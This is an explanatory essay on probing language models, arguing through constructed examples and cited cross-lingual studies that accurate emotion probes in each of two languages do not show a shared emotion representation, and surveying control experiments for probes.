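# Does high probe accuracy within each language show that two languages share the same emotion representation?

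## What a probe measures and what "the same representation" could mean

Probing is a way to study what happens inside a language model. To predict the next piece of a text, the model computes long lists of numbers. Researchers collect these numbers and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a label from them, such as a word's part of speech or the emotion a sentence expresses. Emotion probes work well in English and several other languages, and some papers take this as evidence that a model has one emotion representation for all of them.

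Suppose a team trains one probe to detect anger in English sentences and another to detect it in Spanish sentences, and each reaches 95% accuracy on new sentences in its own language. These results don't show whether the model represents anger the same way in both languages, partly because of what a probe measures and partly because "the same representation" can mean at least six different things.

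### Hidden states and linear probes

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector for each token, called the hidden state or activation, which is often thousands of numbers long. To get a single vector for a whole sentence, researchers choose a layer and usually either take the hidden state at the last token or average the hidden states over many tokens.

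Write h for that vector. A linear probe computes

score = w·h + b

where w is a list of weights as long as h, w·h is the sum of the products of matching entries, and b is a constant. If the score is above zero the probe outputs "anger", otherwise "not anger". Training adjusts w and b on labelled sentences and leaves the language model itself untouched. In geometric terms w is a direction in the space of hidden states, the probe measures how far h lies along it, and b sets the threshold. The accuracy that comes out belongs to the whole arrangement. As Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, stresses, it depends on the probe and its labelled dataset as well as on the model.

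A probe with thousands of weights can memorise a few hundred sentences, so only its accuracy on sentences held out from training is worth reporting. That accuracy must also be compared with chance. An accuracy of 95% is impressive if half the test sentences are angry, because guessing would give 50%. But if only one sentence in twenty is angry, a probe that always outputs "not anger" also scores 95%.

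*Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (Zhang and Zhong, 2025) reports probe accuracy for English. Its dataset has about 400,000 utterances, based on Reddit comments, each labeled as neutral or as one of six emotions. Zhang and Zhong kept 10% for testing and balanced the test set, so chance was one in seven, or about 14%. For Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the probe scored 14.3% at layer 0, where the last token's vector does not yet contain any information from the words before it. Accuracy was 63.6% a quarter of the way through the layers, 72.1% halfway and 79.8% three quarters of the way. The probes were small two-layer networks, so they may have used patterns that no single direction w captures. The labels came from a larger Qwen model, which had also rewritten or invented many of the texts, so accuracy here means agreement with that model's labels.

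### Emotion directions from averages

One can also find a direction for an emotion without training a classifier, by subtracting averages. The best-known example is the April 2026 study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by the company Anthropic. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, began with 171 emotion words. For each word they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character in that state, with an instruction never to use the word or its direct synonyms. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged the hidden states from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be apparent. Then, for each emotion,

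emotion vector = average over that emotion's stories − average across all the emotions

The subtraction removes what all the stories have in common, such as the story format. To clean the vectors further, the team found the main directions along which the model's hidden states vary on emotionally neutral dialogues and removed those directions. Most of the results come from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

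Vectors for similar emotions lie close together, such as fear and anxiety or joy and excitement, and the main axis of variation correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) found a similar axis in two open models, with correlations of up to 0.76 and 0.83. The vectors also affect behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of activities and converted the choices into Elo scores, as used in chess. They then steered the model by adding an emotion vector to its hidden states while it processed some of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Anthropic's plain-language summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), adds that these findings don't show whether models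 feel anything.

In the same study, a probe that scored well above chance on held-out dialogues seemed to fail on other text. The team trained an ordinary probe to identify a speaker's underlying emotion from 15 options, in dialogues where the speaker might be hiding it or talking about something else. On held-out dialogues, the probe scored between 38.6% and 82.6%, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 6.7% for chance. When the team ran it over a large collection of natural documents, the highest-scoring passages had little discernible emotional content. They suspected that the probe had learned quirks of the generated dialogues. Held-out sentences from the same source share its quirks, so it is worth also testing on a second source. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) does this with eight directions built from 7,417 examples in GoEmotions, an emotion-labelled dataset,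 by testing them on both held-out GoEmotions texts and a separate collection of dialogues.

### From two probes to one

The step from the Spanish and English accuracies to a shared representation swaps two claims that look alike:

- For each language there is some probe that detects anger.
- There is some probe that detects anger in each language.

The team in the example has established the first claim. It trained the English probe, with weights w₁, separately from the Spanish probe, with weights w₂, so nothing in the procedure pushed the two sets of weights to be similar. The second claim requires a single w and b that work for both languages. It is easy to construct models in which both probes are perfect but the two languages' codes have nothing in common, as the next section shows.

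Even if a single probe w works in both languages, that does not show that their representations are identical. The score w·h reduces the thousands of numbers in a hidden state h to one, so two hidden states can differ in every direction at right angles to w and still get the same score. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026), linear probes identified which of ten languages a word came from with at least 96% accuracy, against a chance level of 10%, at every layer of every model tested. The hidden states for English and Spanish are therefore not identical as wholes, and a claim of identity can only concern some emotion-related part of them, which the claim needs to specify.

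### Six senses of "same"

The studies in this area use "shared", "universal" and "aligned" to describe several different findings. The table separates them, with English and Spanish standing for any pair of languages.

| Sense | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Decodable in both languages | Some probe recovers the emotion in English, and some probe, perhaps a different one, recovers it in Spanish |
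| Shared readout | One fixed probe recovers it in both |
| Same direction | The English and Spanish emotion directions point the same way |
| Same relational geometry | The pattern of distances among emotions matches, even if one whole arrangement is rotated relative to the other |
| Shared causal role | Changing the same component of the hidden state changes the model's behaviour in the same way in both |
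| Identical representation | For matched content, the emotion-related part of the hidden state is the same in both and has the same effects |

Only a few of the senses in the table imply others. Identity implies all the others, provided the emotion is decodable in the first place. A shared readout implies that the emotion is decodable in both languages. If every emotion keeps its direction from one language to the other, the angles among the emotions also match. Otherwise, one sense can hold without another, so a row does not necessarily include the rows above it.

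A shared direction and a shared readout are the easiest of these to confuse. Suppose anger moves the hidden state in the same direction in both languages, but all Spanish sentences, including calm ones, start far enough along that direction to pass the English probe's threshold. The probe then labels every Spanish sentence angry, even though the direction is shared. Two languages can also share a readout without sharing a direction. If English anger and Spanish anger move the hidden state at right angles to each other, a probe whose w lies halfway between those directions can detect both, but a probe trained on English alone might never find that w.

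Two sets of emotion vectors can have matching relational geometry even when their directions differ. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sofroniew and colleagues built one set of vectors for the emotion of whoever is speaking in a dialogue and another for the emotion of the other party. The two vectors for a given emotion are nearly at right angles, yet the pairwise similarities among the 171 emotions are much the same in both sets. Whether a researcher reports a close match or almost none therefore depends on whether they compare these similarities or the individual vectors.

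Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, make the same distinction for languages. They call matching neighbourhoods "similarity" and reserve "alignment" for the case where a probe trained on one language works on the other without refitting. They trained small transformers on pairs of artificial languages with the same abstract grammar but different surface rules. When no training sentence mixed the two languages, the models' representations of translated sentences became similar in shape, but adding more data never produced substantial alignment.

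A probe can pick up information that the model doesn't use, so showing that the information has a causal role takes separate evidence. Belinkov describes experiments in which deleting a property that probes could easily read did not necessarily reduce the model's performance much. A shared causal role also doesn't guarantee that two languages represent the same content with similar vectors. In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) trained small transformers to add in two artificial languages with no tokens in common, using 113 numbers and sums that wrap around like hours on a clock. The hidden states for the answers in the two languages varied within nearly the same eight-dimensional region, with an overlap of 0.944 on a scale where 1 is complete, against 0.211 for random regions. Deleting the region found with one language cut accuracy in the other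 by 98.9 percentage points, so by that test the two languages depend on the same component. But the vectors for the same number in the two languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.015, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. When the researchers read the model's answer to a sum in one language through the other language's output tokens, it was right 1.1% of the time, barely above chance.

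They then added a second task, picking the larger of two numbers. The cosine rose to 0.843, so the directions now largely agreed, but the success rate of cross-language reading rose to only 12.5%. The experiment used numbers in a toy model, and emotions in a large model may behave differently. It does show that a high cosine is not a substitute for testing cross-language reading directly.

Two sets of directions that differ may still be related by a mapping. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) tests this between two models that handle images and text. Emotion vectors taken from one model had essentially no selective effect when inserted into the other. When transformed with a mapping learned from both models' activations on neutral faces, the same vectors strongly raised the probability of the matching emotion. Whether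 to call that "the same representation" is partly a choice of words. But a single model doesn't necessarily apply such a mapping internally, so if its English and Spanish representations match only after a rotation, a mechanism that uses one will not automatically work on the other.

### Why sharing is plausible before anyone trains a probe

Careful people have reasons to infer a shared representation from an accurate probe in each language. A multilingual model processes English and Spanish sentences with the same layers and weights, with no separate module for Spanish. Translations also share meaning, which affects what text is likely to come next. Anthropic points out that an angry customer writes a different message from a satisfied one, so a model needs some grasp of emotion to predict the text. The same is true of customers writing in Spanish. A model that has learned what tends to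 follow anger in English would also save capacity by applying that knowledge to Spanish.

There is evidence that languages share representations in related cases. Doshi and colleagues review findings that a sentence and its translation have the most similar hidden states in the middle layers, and that a model fine-tuned on a task in one language can often perform it in another without further training. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) describes probes that separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in six languages. Fewer probes succeeded when tested on a language other than the one they were fitted on, but some did in each of the five models. The paper leaves open whether this transfer comes from structure the languages have in common or from pressure to handle multilingual data efficiently. The Sonnet study gives a small hint of sharing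 for emotion. The five tokens that its "surprised" vector promotes most include the Chinese character 震, which appears in a common word for "shocked", although the vectors were built from English stories.

None of this guarantees that two languages share a representation. Riemenschneider and Frank's arithmetic models also used one set of weights for languages that described the same world, yet the numbers did not line up across languages when the models were trained on addition alone. Their explanation is that addition does not determine which number in one language corresponds to which in the other, so the models did not have to learn the correspondence. Natural text contains many more clues, including loanwords, translated passages and sentences that mix languages. Riemenschneider and Frank expect languages with less training data to align less reliably, so Spanish would be more likely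 to align than a language that rarely appears in the training data.

So it is reasonable to start out thinking that English and Spanish anger probably share a good deal. If the Spanish probe had failed, a shared linear code would have looked much less likely, and the two 95% figures rule out that failure. But a model with one anger code for both languages would produce two accurate probes, and so would a model with two unrelated codes. The figures therefore barely change the odds between those two possibilities, and someone who is convinced of sharing after seeing them is relying mostly on the reasons they had beforehand.

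## Constructed models in which both probes succeed without a shared code

Probes can be accurate in two languages that don't share an emotion code, as models with hidden states of only two or three numbers show. These models are small enough to check by hand. Let s be the emotion of a sentence, with s = +1 for joy and s = −1 for anger. Half the sentences in each language, A and B, are joyful, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. A probe with weights w outputs "joy" if its score w·h on the hidden state h is above zero and "anger" otherwise. Within-language accuracy is a probe's accuracy on new sentences in the language it was trained on. Transfer accuracy is the same probe's accuracy on the other language, without refitting.

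### Separate codes and a pooled probe

Suppose the hidden state of every sentence in language A is (s, 0) and that of every sentence in language B is (0, s), where s encodes whether the sentence is joyful or angry. A probe with weights (1, 0) computes s for each A sentence and scores 100%. A probe with weights (0, 1) does the same for B. Applied to B, A's probe computes 1×0 + 0×s = 0 for every sentence, so joyful and angry sentences get the same label and half the answers are wrong. Moving the threshold wouldn't help, because the score doesn't depend on s. Setting the first number to zero would also erase emotion from A and leave B unchanged.

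The English and Spanish probes could have reached their 95% accuracies without the two languages sharing a code for emotion. Their scores show only that emotion is decodable in both languages.

In this example, a single set of weights can also reach 100% accuracy on both languages, so training one probe on both together would not show that they share a code. The weights (1, 1), which are the sum of the two separate probes' weights, give s + 0 for A and 0 + s for B.

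The same trick works in almost any model. Let u and v be vectors of length 1, and let the hidden states be s times u in A and s times v in B. The weights u + v then give the score s(1 + u·v) in both languages, where u·v is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. The score has the right sign unless the cosine is −1, in which case joy in one language points exactly where anger points in the other. A space with thousands of dimensions also has room for the emotion directions of dozens of languages, all at right angles to each other, and the sum of those directions would work for all of them. A successful pooled probe therefore shows that the languages share a readout, but because nearly any pair of codes would allow this, it doesn't show whether the model uses one code or two.

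If equal random noise in both numbers limits the separate probes to 95% accuracy, the pooled probe reaches only about 88% because it picks up the noise from both. Such a gap is a reason to suspect separate codes, although a harder mix of training sentences could also cause one. A cleaner test is to leave B out of the training data and measure transfer accuracy to B.

### A shifted baseline

Low transfer accuracy can occur even when two languages share an emotion direction. Let A sentences have the hidden state (s, 0) again, and let B sentences have (s + 3, 0). Emotion now moves the hidden state along the same direction and by the same amount in both languages. A's probe gives joyful B sentences a score of 4 and angry ones a score of 2. Both scores are above zero, so the probe labels every B sentence joyful and its accuracy is 50%, the same as when the codes had nothing in common.

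Researchers can distinguish the two cases by ranking the scores. Here every joyful B sentence scores higher than every angry one, whereas with separate codes they all scored zero. Researchers can also subtract each language's average hidden state before applying the probe. B's average is (3, 0), so subtracting it leaves (s, 0), and transfer accuracy rises to 100%.

This correction needs B text but no B labels, though the A and B samples must have a similar mix of emotions. If 90% of the B sentences were angry, their average would be (2.2, 0), and subtracting it would put the angry ones at −0.2, close enough to the threshold for a little noise to misclassify them.

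A transfer accuracy at chance is therefore not enough to conclude that two languages encode emotion separately. The researcher's correction also doesn't prove that the model treats them alike, because the model may not make a similar adjustment itself. If a later component responded whenever the first number was positive, for example, it would respond to every B sentence, including the angry ones.

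### Two probes for one code

Comparing the weights of the two probes can mislead, because the weights can differ even when the languages share a representation. Suppose the hidden state is (s, s) in both languages, so the model stores emotion as two identical numbers. Any weights with a positive sum separate joy from anger perfectly. Training might produce (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B, for instance because the second number is noisier in the A sample and the first is noisier in the B sample. The cosine between these weight vectors is 0, yet each probe scores 100% on the other language, and the hidden states for matched sentences are the same.

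Someone who compared only the probe weights would conclude that the model has two unrelated codes, when it has one. The mistake is to treat the weights as a description of how emotion changes the hidden state, when they are just one way to tell the classes apart. Taking the difference between the average hidden states avoids the mistake in this case. The average joyful state is (1, 1) and the average angry state is (−1, −1), so the difference is (2, 2) in both languages and the cosine is 1. This matters when interpreting any cosine between emotion directions in a real model, where thousands of dimensions leave plenty of room for redundancy.

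### A shared surface cue

High transfer accuracy can also mislead. Suppose sentences in language A have the hidden state (s, s, 0) and sentences in language B have (s, 0, s). The first number tracks a surface cue that writers use the same way in both languages, such as a smiling or scowling emoji. The second number holds what the model infers from the words in A, and the third holds what it infers from the words in B.

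A probe trained on A might have the weights (1, 1, 0). It computes 2s in A and s in B, so its accuracy is 100% on both. But it transfers to B only because of the emoji. Without them, the hidden states are (0, s, 0) in A and (0, 0, s) in B, and the same probe is still 100% accurate in A but outputs 0 for every B sentence. If an angry B sentence has a smiling emoji, its state is (1, 0, −1), which the probe labels joyful. On a test set made only of such mismatches, the probe would get every sentence wrong.

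The languages here share a code for emoji, which the model may well use. So perfect transfer doesn't establish that they share a code for the emotional meaning of words.

Shared tokens have comparable effects in trained models. In *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, Leino and Tiedemann (2026) compared the hidden states of English sentences with those of their Finnish translations. Translations were more similar than random pairs of sentences even in an untrained model. Names and other tokens common to both languages may explain this. *False Friends Are Not Foes* (2025) describes bilingual models whose two languages shared only tokens with dissimilar meanings. Those tokens still aligned across the two languages because each was the same token in both.

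### A rotated arrangement

With more than two emotions, we can compare the pattern of distances between them. Suppose four emotions lie on a circle of radius 1. In language A, joy is at the north, fear at the east, sadness at the south and anger at the west. Language B rotates this arrangement clockwise by 90 degrees, so joy is at the east, fear at the south, sadness at the west and anger at the north. In both languages, neighbouring emotions are about 1.41 apart and opposite ones are 2 apart, so any measure that compares distances among emotions will give a perfect match.

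A classifier that assigns each hidden state to the nearest of A's four centres scores 100% in A but 0% in B, where guessing would give 25%. It fails because joy in B lies where A has fear, fear lies where A has sadness, and so on around the circle. Matching relational geometry therefore doesn't guarantee a shared readout. The errors are so regular that a single rotation would correct them all, but the right rotation can't be identified from the distances alone. A square looks the same after any of four rotations, or eight rearrangements counting mirror images, so finding the right one requires labelled or translated B sentences. Real emotions are less symmetrical, which leaves fewer possible alignments.

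Geometry can match even between models that share no weights. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) compared language models that had each learned a single language. On a similarity score that runs from 0 to 1 and ignores rotations, the average over 36 language pairs was 0.78 for translated sentences and 0.17 when they shuffled the pairing. One rotation, fitted on translated sentences, mapped one model's hidden states onto another's. Inserting a rotated state from the English model into a German model usually changed the German model's answer about a country's capital to the English model's answer. They conclude that such alignment can come from the structure of language itself. If so, we would expect English and Spanish emotions to have a similar layout even in two separate models, so a similar layout within one model is weak evidence that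 it uses a single code for both.

The same thing can happen inside one model. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, trained a 360-million-parameter model on two copies of English that differed only in which token stood for each word piece. They compared the vectors the model had learned for these tokens, on scales where 0 is what a random pairing gives and 1 means identical. The overall geometry of the two copies matched at 0.682, but the cosine between the two vectors for the same word piece was only 0.012. That cosine rose to 0.560 after a linear mapping fitted on other tokens.

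Gaber and colleagues also planted invented facts in the training text, such as a spice made from celery stalks, and controlled how often each appeared in each copy. They estimated how much a mention in one copy helped the model answer questions in the other, as a percentage of how much a mention in the same copy helped. The result was −2.6%, which they treat as indistinguishable from zero, and a model with 7 billion parameters did no better. In effect, each model had learned English separately from each copy, using one set of weights.

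### Othello in several languages

In *mOthello*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2024) ran an early version of this kind of experiment with the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black or white pieces on a 64-square board and flip the opponent's pieces they enclose. Earlier researchers had trained a transformer to continue lists of moves with a legal move, and found that probes could read the board position from its hidden states. Hua and colleagues wrote the same games in several artificial languages. Some languages had one token per move, some used between one and three, and some named the column and the row separately. The board position is the same whichever language records the game.

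Their "cross-lingual alignment probe" is a transfer test. They trained a small two-layer network on hidden states from 800 games in one language to label each square as empty, black or white, then tested it on games in another language without retraining. In a model trained on two languages with no tokens in common, the probe labelled 96.5% of squares correctly in its own language and 52.7% in the other. A probe trained and tested in the same language scored 53.9% at layer 0, before the model had processed the moves, so 52.7% indicates very little transfer. This experiment parallels the English and Spanish case but includes the transfer measurement missing there.

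The model developed a shared board representation once the languages had some tokens in common, which Hua and colleagues call anchor tokens. For two languages with one token per move, a single anchor raised transfer accuracy to 82%, and two raised it to 97%. Pairs that wrote their moves in different formats needed four anchors to reach 97%. Two languages with no common tokens also reached 97% if each shared four with a third language. When the team trained one model on 20 languages without anchors, the languages formed clusters, and probes transferred well within a cluster but poorly between clusters.

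For some pairs that included the more complicated formats, the probe returned an almost perfect board with black and white swapped. Hua and colleagues counted these boards as successes in these figures, reasoning that a colour-swapped board contains the same information. That scoring is reasonable for a claim about relational geometry but too generous for a claim about a shared readout, because a mechanism that relied on the first language's colours would get every piece wrong in the second.

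In aligned models, the shared representation also affected the model's next moves. The researchers used probes to edit the hidden state as if the board had changed, then checked the next moves against the edited board. The average error was 0.19 with a probe from the same language and 0.20 with one from the other language, compared with about 2.7 with no edit.

Even so, training in one language did not improve predictions in the other. Hua and colleagues first trained models on games that all began with the same three moves, to leave room for improvement, and then continued training on games with varied openings in only one language. With eight anchor tokens, the two languages' board representations were well aligned, but predictions in the second language got worse. They improved when both languages used a shared output vocabulary, which suggests that the problem lay between the board representation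 and the separate output tokens. Similarly, a model could represent anger identically in English and Spanish and still not apply what it learns about angry English-speaking customers to Spanish-speaking ones.

Alignment between natural languages can also change without a matching change in transfer. In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) trained 39 one-billion-parameter models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, alone or in pairs with English. They varied only the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Tokenizers that gave each language more of the vocabulary made translated sentences align earlier in the network. For English and German, the first layer where at least 90% of sentences were closest to their own translation moved from layer 13 to layer 10. The benefit of bilingual training, measured by how well the model predicted text compared with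 a monolingual one, stayed within half a percentage point of its average. However, the upper layers were already well aligned with the tokenizer that gave each language the least vocabulary, so the experiment changed where alignment begins more than whether it occurs.

### Arithmetic in two languages

Riemenschneider and Frank's arithmetic models show more exactly when representations line up. The researchers varied the tasks and, for each combination, analysed 20 models that scored at least 98% on unseen problems in every task and language. Their main test was again to read a model's answer to a problem in one language through the other language's 113 number tokens, where guessing would be right 0.9% of the time.

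Models trained only on addition fail this test for much the same reason as the rotated compass. Renaming every number in the questions one higher and every answer two higher turns 2 + 3 = 5 into 3 + 4 = 7, which is still true. Multiplying all the numbers by the same nonzero constant also preserves the sums. Because the arithmetic wraps around at 113, combining these shifts and multiplications gives 113 × 112 = 12,656 possible renamings.

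Subtraction allows fewer correspondences. Raising both numbers in a question by one doesn't change their difference, and any number minus itself is zero, so zero must correspond to zero. Multiplication can still rearrange the other answers. Adding the task of picking the larger of two numbers fixes their order, leaving only one correspondence.

The trained models largely matched this analysis. The table's two middle columns give the success rate of reading answers across languages. The last two give the transfer accuracy of a linear probe trained on one language's hidden states to answer a yes-or-no question, for which chance is 50%.

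| Tasks in both languages | Reading answer 0 | Reading other answers | "Is the answer 0?" | "Is the answer 1?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.6% | 1.1% | 50.2% | 50.2% |
| Addition, taught twice under two names | 5.5% | 1.2% | 49.3% | 51.8% |
| Subtraction | 77.5% | 1.1% | 84.3% | 50.2% |
| Addition and subtraction | 65.8% | 0.6% | 85.7% | 50.5% |
| Addition and picking the larger number | 27.3% | 12.3% | 75.9% | 73.5% |

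Teaching addition twice made little difference, so extra training does not explain why the languages aligned. Changing the architecture had an effect similar to teaching subtraction. When Riemenschneider and Frank made each language use the same vector for a number in both questions and answers, models trained only on addition aligned zero in 35 of 40 language directions, up from 1 of 40.

In the subtraction models, a probe for zero transfers well while a probe for one stays at chance. Two languages can therefore share a representation of one item but not of its neighbour. If the same is true of emotions, successful transfer for anger would be little evidence of transfer for disgust, and an average over emotions would hide the difference.

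Of the 20 subtraction models, 11 translated zero correctly both ways and 9 did so only one way. In the direction that failed, the typical model turned zero into the same wrong number in about 95% of problems, just as every joyful B sentence lands on fear in the rotated compass. A team that tested only an English probe on Spanish could miss a failure in the other direction.

In the last row, yes-or-no probes transfer across languages at around 75%, although probes for the exact answer seldom do. Deciding whether an answer is zero takes less precision than choosing among 113 numbers, so the transfer of an "angry or not" probe may not extend to a probe with many emotion labels.

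The researchers needed 72 training runs to get the 20 models for that row, and most of the rejected models narrowly missed the 98% threshold. The 20 models are therefore a selected group, but this doesn't weaken the argument, which concerns what follows from excellent performance in both languages.

Languages don't always align, however rich the world they describe. English text surely constrains the meanings of its words far more than addition constrains numbers, but the two copies of English in Gaber and colleagues' experiment still didn't align. Those constraints make one correspondence between the copies the right one, but training may not find it.

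### Names, loanwords and translations

Someone who believes in a shared emotion code can reply that toy languages may lack the names, numerals, loanwords, emoji and translations that link English and Spanish.

Good evidence supports the reply. One or two anchor tokens greatly changed the Othello models. Gaber and colleagues found a similar effect when they let their two copies of English share the most frequent 2% of tokens, which make up about half of running text. The value of a mention in the other copy rose from roughly zero to 59.9%. In *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026), a model with 1.7 billion parameters that was learning to translate words among nine languages relied early on copying tokens that the languages share, and later developed mechanisms that also worked for word pairs without shared tokens. Shared tokens may not be essential, since *False Friends Are Not Foes* found some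 alignment of similar meanings between languages that had none in common.

Translations seem to matter less than the reply implies. Leino and Tiedemann trained four models on English and Finnish, with translated sentence pairs making up between 0% and 5% of the training text. All four developed partly shared representations, and by the end of training the amount of translated text had little or no effect on how well the languages aligned. Translations may have sped up alignment early in training.

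Shared tokens help only if they mean the same thing in both languages. When Gaber and colleagues gave both copies of English the same tokens but scrambled which word each stood for in one copy, the value of a mention in the other copy was −2.6% again. In a model of English and Arabic, they also replaced Arabic words with English ones wherever a single token matched. This raised the value only from 0.9% to 1.6%, far less than sharing the same proportion of tokens did between two copies of English.

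Some toy languages do share names and numerals. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on facts about when and where people were born and died. The two artificial languages used the same tokens for people, cities and years, and differed only in the sentences around them. The models recalled more than 99% of facts in the language each was learned in. Their accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%. One model's accuracy across languages was perfect for years but not for cities.

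According to Blum and colleagues, representations separate when a language is easy to recognise and helps to predict the answer, as when Spanish texts mention Spanish cities more often. Language could also help to predict emotion. For example, if most of a model's Finnish text came from complaint forums, the language alone would predict anger.

The constructed models prove that high probe accuracy within each language doesn't establish a shared emotion representation, and one such model would be enough to prove it. A model can perform almost perfectly in two languages, use the same weights for both and arrange its contents in matching patterns, yet still have codes that don't correspond. The constructed models can't show how often real models represent emotions separately in each language, and the reply gives reasons to think that complete separation is rare between languages like English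 and Spanish.

The loanwords and emoji in the reply are also surface cues that can let a probe transfer between languages without a shared code for meaning. If a team cites them as a reason to expect a shared representation of anger, it has to remove them from the test sentences before counting successful transfer as evidence of one.

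## What control experiments within one language can establish

Before comparing two languages, a researcher needs to know what each probe detects in its own language. If the English probe detects emoji or complaints about landlords instead of anger, neither its 95% accuracy nor its success on Spanish is much evidence about how the model represents anger. Control experiments compare a probe's accuracy with what it could have reached without relying on a representation of emotion. Most of these controls come from research on grammar, but they can be used for emotion with some changes.

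### Random labels and selectivity

A probe is itself trained, so it might learn a task by memorising the label for each word, for instance that "furious" goes with anger. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, from 45 possible tags, using the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model.

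For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and kept it fixed. If "dog" drew the tag for past-tense verbs, every "dog" in the training and test sentences counted as a past-tense verb. Nothing about English connects a word to its random tag, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the word and remembering the tag. Hewitt and Liang then trained the same type of probe on both tasks and computed

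selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on control labels

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, limited to 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The four probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags. But the large network can learn nearly any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3% is weak evidence that ELMo itself sorts words by part of speech. Shrinking the network to 10 hidden units lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 12.2 points on the random ones. On a harder task, finding which other word each word depends on grammatically, the large network was slightly more accurate with arbitrary labels (93.0%) than with real ones (92.3%).

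An emotion study can't use this control directly, because whole sentences, unlike words, rarely appear in both the training and test data. If a team shuffled the anger labels among sentences, a probe would score about 50% on new sentences however well it had memorised the old ones. The random labels have to attach to something that does recur, such as topic. A team could flip a coin for each topic, so that every sentence about landlords counts as "angry" and every sentence about trains as "calm", whatever emotion it expresses. A high score would show that the probe can use topic, but not that it did so when trained on the real labels.

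### Untrained models and simple text features

Another control uses an untrained network with the same architecture as the model. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's word vectors through a network with random weights, and a linear probe identified 96.3% of the real tags. The trained model's first layer gave 97.2% and its second layer 96.6%, so most of the accuracy came from knowing which word was present. Selectivity was 20.6 points for the untrained network, 26.0 for the first layer and 31.4 for the second. Hewitt and Liang infer that probes on the second layer rely much less on word identity, even though their accuracy is barely above the untrained baseline.

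The result depends on how much of the model is untrained. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's own word vectors, so comparing against their baseline shows what context adds to those vectors. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, reset every weight in GPT-2. A linear probe's accuracy on parts of speech fell from 89.6% to 38.8%, compared with 12.6% for always guessing the most common tag.

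Li and colleagues also found that accuracy on the control task's random tags is an imperfect measure of the probe's capacity to memorise, because it also depends on the model the probe is attached to. A linear probe learned 48.8% of the random tags from the trained GPT-2 and 35.8% from the reset one, while a small network learned 69.6% and 45.7%. Selectivity therefore depends on how easily words can be recognised from the hidden states as well as on the probe.

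The two controls can rank methods differently. Li and colleagues proposed replacing the probe with a learned prefix that gets GPT-2 itself to output the tag. The prefix scored 94.3% on the trained model and 13.1% on the reset one, so by the untrained baseline it learned the least on its own. But it also learned 74.5% of the random tags on the trained model, which gave it the lowest selectivity of the three methods. An emotion study should report both controls. A selectivity of 30 points in English and 20 in Spanish wouldn't show that the emotion representations differ, because Spanish words may be easier to recognise from the hidden states.

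A third baseline is a classifier trained on the text alone, without the model's hidden states. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) argues for this baseline in a different setting, where probes are used to detect whether a model saw a benchmark's questions during training. A probe trained to separate two sets of texts can use any difference between them, so Braun compares it with the strongest classifier that uses only surface features. Suppose a classifier that only counts words identifies angry Spanish sentences with 93% accuracy. Then two points of the Spanish probe's 95% accuracy can be attributed to information in the hidden states beyond word counts.

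Those two points need an error margin that includes uncertainty in the baseline. When Braun re-estimated a baseline correction on different splits of the data, the correction varied more than the random variation the significance test allowed for. Including this uncertainty raised the p-value of the paper's one apparently significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

### The information-theoretic objection

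Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea behind selectivity. They define probing as estimating mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here T is the label and R is the hidden state. H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the hidden state, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's average prediction error, measured as cross-entropy, can't be lower than H(T | R), so subtracting that error from H(T) gives a lower bound on the information R carries about T. A probe with lower error gives a closer estimate. On this view, researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train and shouldn't penalise probes for memorising, because knowing individual words is part of knowing a language.

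Their next argument casts doubt on probing as a whole. A model computes its hidden states from the sentence by a fixed rule, so the hidden states can't contain more information about the sentence's grammar than the sentence itself does. If different sentences always produce different hidden states, the hidden states contain exactly as much.

The same argument applies to emotion. English and Spanish readers can usually tell an angry sentence from a calm one, so the information is in the text. Any model that keeps different sentences distinct preserves that information, even if its weights are random. Perfect probes with unlimited data could therefore decode emotion in both languages from almost any model.

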